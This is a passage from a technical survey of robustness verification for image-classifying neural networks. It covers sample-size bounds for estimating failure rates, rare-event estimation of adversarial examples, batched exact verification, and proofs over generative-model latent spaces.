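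Molecular models provide evidence for both sides. A molecule's energy does not depend on which way it faces, so exact invariance is correct here, and King and colleagues cite several equivariant networks that have improved predictions about molecules. But AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 to predict the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the rotation-equivariant processing of AlphaFold 2 and was trained on randomly rotated structures instead. It was still more accurate than AlphaFold 2. This shows that a leading model could do without equivariant processing, but not that dropping it improved accuracy, because many other parts of the system changed at the same time.

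The choice between built-in and learned invariance matters more for verification than these accuracy figures suggest. A network with exact built-in invariance needs no further proof of it, and every local certificate extends to the whole orbit. A network that learned invariance may behave just as well on every image tested, but training doesn't prove that it will on other images. A developer who wants that proof has to search the whole input space, as VHAGaR does for small networks.

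## Estimating robustness over the inputs that are likely to occur

Nearly all possible images are noise, so proving a property for every image may be more than any user needs, and a counterexample may be a pattern that no camera will ever record. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) argues that developers have to examine the failures a tool finds and may stop using the tool if most of those failures are meaningless images.

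Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen have no formal description of the meaningful images, so they use the set of all images as a safe over-approximation. Any property that holds for every image also holds for the meaningful ones. Networks in real use can also receive unnatural images, such as stripes or static from a broken sensor, or a printed pattern that an attacker shows the camera.

Researchers have narrowed the claim either by estimating how often a network fails on inputs from a realistic source or by having the verifier consider only images that a generative model can produce.

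### How many samples are enough

Suppose we draw n images independently from some source, run a local verifier on each, and count as a failure every image without a certificate. Let p be the true failure rate over the source and p̂ the rate in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that they differ by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−2nt²).

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives n = ln(40)/(2t²). Estimating the failure rate to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 images. This number doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many images.

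The property can be robustness to rotation. At Super-DeepG's 0.4 seconds per digit, checking 18,400 digits would take about two hours. Even if the 100 digits behind its certified rate of 98% were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only that the rate over similar digits is above 84%. (An exact calculation with the binomial distribution raises this to 93%.)

Like any test-set percentage, the estimate applies to future inputs only if they come from the same source as the sample. The sample must also exclude any images used in training.

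Even a large sample can miss rare failures. If one image in 10,000 fails, a sample of 18,400 has a 16% chance of containing no failures. At that failure rate, a camera that records 30 such images a second would produce a failure about every five and a half minutes on average. No finite sample can show that the failure rate is zero. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 samples without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

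Some measures average the degree of robustness instead of counting failures. Ruan, Wu and colleagues, in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define global robustness as the average maximal safe radius over a test set. *GREAT Score* (2023) averages a local robustness score over generated images. Its theorem requires about 3.2 million samples to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. These averages help compare networks, but a network with a high average can still have almost no robustness on a few images.

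### Adversarial examples that random noise misses

For a large network, even the local checks may take too long. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replace each proof with an estimate of the share of slightly altered copies of an image that change class. This share can be tiny. If it is one in 10^10, testing 100,000 random copies will almost certainly find none that change class, but an attacker who searches deliberately may still find one.

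Their method estimates such shares by *multi-level splitting*. It starts with 200 random copies of an image and keeps the 20 with the smallest margins. It then randomly alters those 20 to produce 200 new copies, accepting only alterations that keep the margin at least as small. Each round reaches a region about a tenth as likely as the previous one. If the margin reaches zero after ten rounds, about one copy in 10^10 changes class.

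Splitting took over 90 seconds per image, so Li and colleagues applied it to only 60 of 800 handwritten characters. For the others, they predicted the share from the average and spread of the margins among 200 random copies. The characters came from a *probabilistic program*, a hand-designed model with random variables that its designers fit to real examples.

The procedure took just under two hours. The estimated share of copies that changed class was at most 10^-5 for 95.0% of the characters, at most 10^-10 for 86.4%, and at most 10^-15 for 73.5%. Many characters that would pass a test with 100,000 random copies therefore have adversarial examples. In about the same time, plain random sampling covered only 25 characters and could not measure shares as small as 10^-10. Because the method stops after 20 rounds, it does not prove that a character has no adversarial examples.

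Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise definitions that stack one probability on another. A typical definition requires high confidence that, for most inputs, only a small share of the neighbours are misclassified, and each of these thresholds needs its own justification. Their alternative, *tower robustness*, is based on the tower law of probability, which implies that averaging the failure rates of individual inputs gives the failure rate for a random perturbation of a random input. A single rate is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. A rate of 1% could mean that every image fails for 1% of its neighbours, or that 1% of images fail for all of theirs.

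### One sample for every threshold

Blohm et al. use the same sample of images for every confidence threshold τ and radius r. For each image, they record the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An image violates the asymmetric confidence condition if the confidence is at least τ and the distance is less than r. If we plot distance horizontally and confidence vertically, the violations for any τ and r lie in a rectangle in the upper left.

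For regions with a simple shape, a large enough random sample very probably has a point in every region that contains at least a chosen share q of the inputs. A region with no sampled points therefore very probably contains less than q of the inputs. The sample size needed depends only on q, the required confidence and the shape of the regions.

With q = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, the method needs 989,534 images. If at least 1% of inputs reach the confidence threshold and the region is empty, fewer than 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of those confident inputs can violate the condition. A user can use a new image's confidence to find a radius within which similarly confident images are nearly always robust.

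Blohm et al. tested this in 230 trials on 40 networks. For the largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, the estimate took 39 minutes on average after standard training and about five hours after adversarial training. These runs used an attack to measure the distances. An attack can miss the nearest adversarial example and so overestimate the distance. Bound propagation gives distances guaranteed to contain no adversarial example, but it takes longer. It took about four hours for a digit classifier with 1.7 million parameters, using only 31,635 images. A sample of that size limits violations to 5% of the confident inputs instead of 1%.

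On 10,000 unseen test images, 211 of the 230 trials were consistent with the guarantee. The sampled images were validation images with random noise added, and Blohm et al. suspect that most of the 19 exceptions occurred because these images differ from real ones.

They also prove how such a mismatch weakens the guarantee. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event, and let m be the share of inputs that reach the threshold. The bound then rises from q/m to

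(q + Λ)/(m − Λ).

For q = 0.0001 and m = 0.01, a mismatch of Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

### Verifying neighbourhoods in groups

Exact local proofs are possible for small networks, but running thousands of them takes a long time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that checks several epsilon-balls together.

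Merging the balls at the input does not work well, because even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel. A box around both would contain far too many other images. BaVerLy instead bounds each ball separately up to a middle layer, where images of the same class tend to produce more similar values. From there, it solves one mixed-integer program for the whole group. The program has a binary variable for each ball, and exactly one of them must equal 1.

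If the program has no solution, every ball in the group is robust. If it has a solution, the variable that equals 1 identifies a ball that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that ball alone and continues with the rest, reusing its earlier calculations. It groups images that activate nearly the same ReLUs to keep the number of unstable neurons low. It also learns during the run which group size works best.

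On sets of 100 images, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. The largest gain was on a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs at ε = 0.03, where the time fell from 23.6 hours to 5.75. At that rate, the 18,400 checks in the Hoeffding example would take about 44 days instead of six months. The speedup should be somewhat greater on larger sets, because they contain more similar images to group. If a range of transformations, such as rotation angles, is divided into pieces, the method could also group those pieces.

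### Putting a generator in front of the classifier

A *generative model*, or generator, turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The list is a point in the generator's *latent space*, and nearby points usually produce similar images. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use this space to define which images count. They connect the output of a generator G to the input of a classifier C, which gives a single network

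z → G(z) → C(G(z)).

A verifier can treat this as an ordinary network whose input is z. A proof over a box of latent points covers every image the generator produces from that box.

Fijalkow and Gupta train a separate generator for each digit, so the choice of generator determines the correct label. If G_8 produces only 8s, we require C(G_8(z)) = 8 for every z in the box. This requirement involves one run with a known answer, so the fade from a 3 to a 7 is no longer an obstacle. For a rotation with matrix R, we could similarly require C(R·G_8(z)) = 8.

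The combined network has fewer unknown inputs if the latent space has fewer dimensions than the image, but it has more neurons. Fijalkow and Gupta's generator has 2,576 neurons in its hidden layers, compared with 448 in their medium-sized classifier.

They call a classifier globally robust if, for a random latent point, the probability that all points within ε of it produce correctly classified images is at least 1 − δ. Estimating this probability by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of local proofs, each lasting from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so they did not attempt it. Instead, they measured how often classifiers gave generated images the intended label. They used two generators, one trained on ordinary MNIST digits and the other on digits that included rotated, sheared and shifted copies.

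| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator with transformed digits | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, standard training | 99.38% | 93.80% | 99.80% |
| Large, trained on transformed digits | 99.25% | 97.66% | 99.84% |
| Adversarial training | 98.87% | 93.17% | 99.6% |
| Defensive distillation | 99.64% | 94.78% | 99.17% |

These classifiers score nearly the same on the test set, but their scores differ more on the generator with transformed digits. Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that the robust training methods in the last two rows capture natural transformations better than standard training. The table gives little support for this, since one of these methods scores lower than standard training and the other scores only a point higher.

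They also searched for pairs of nearby latent points whose images were classified differently, and found some within a minute. Searches guided by realistic data find more meaningful faults, but *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that such searches give no deterministic guarantee.

Later work uses formal proofs in this setting. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a network to turn a physical configuration into an image, then verifies that a second network estimates the right values from the image. The first network is a learned version of the rendering procedure that Seshia and colleagues proposed. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies controllers over regions of a latent space, with separate checks for changes in brightness and motion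 blur. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (February 2026) applies formal verification to networks that transmit the meaning of a message instead of its exact bits.

*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) avoids having to analyse the generator's extra neurons. Its classifier and generator share the layers that turn an image into a latent point, so the verifier can start from that point and analyse only the classifier's remaining layers.

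### When the generator is wrong

The value of a proof of this kind depends on the quality of the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 of them correctly. The other four were unrecognisable or looked like a different digit. A classifier required to give the intended label for every latent point would therefore have to give some labels that people would reject.

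Many generators draw their random inputs, called latent values, from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) warns that extreme values can produce garbage, so it requires a property to hold only with high probability over the latent values. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a *flow*, a generator that can also run backwards, which makes it possible to calculate how likely any image is. The verifier can then search only among sufficiently likely images. In VeriFlow's tests, the incomplete verifier ERAN was about 50 times as fast as Marabou at the smallest input size.

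Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got nearly the same results from both for every classifier. This suggests that the particular training images matter little, but both halves came from the same collection, so they would share any gaps in it.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a failed proof helps locate the problem. A person can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier mislabelled a good image or the generator produced a bad one. A successful proof does not show what the generator leaves out. If the generator never draws a 7 with a bar through the stem, the proof does not cover such 7s, and no counterexample will reveal the gap.
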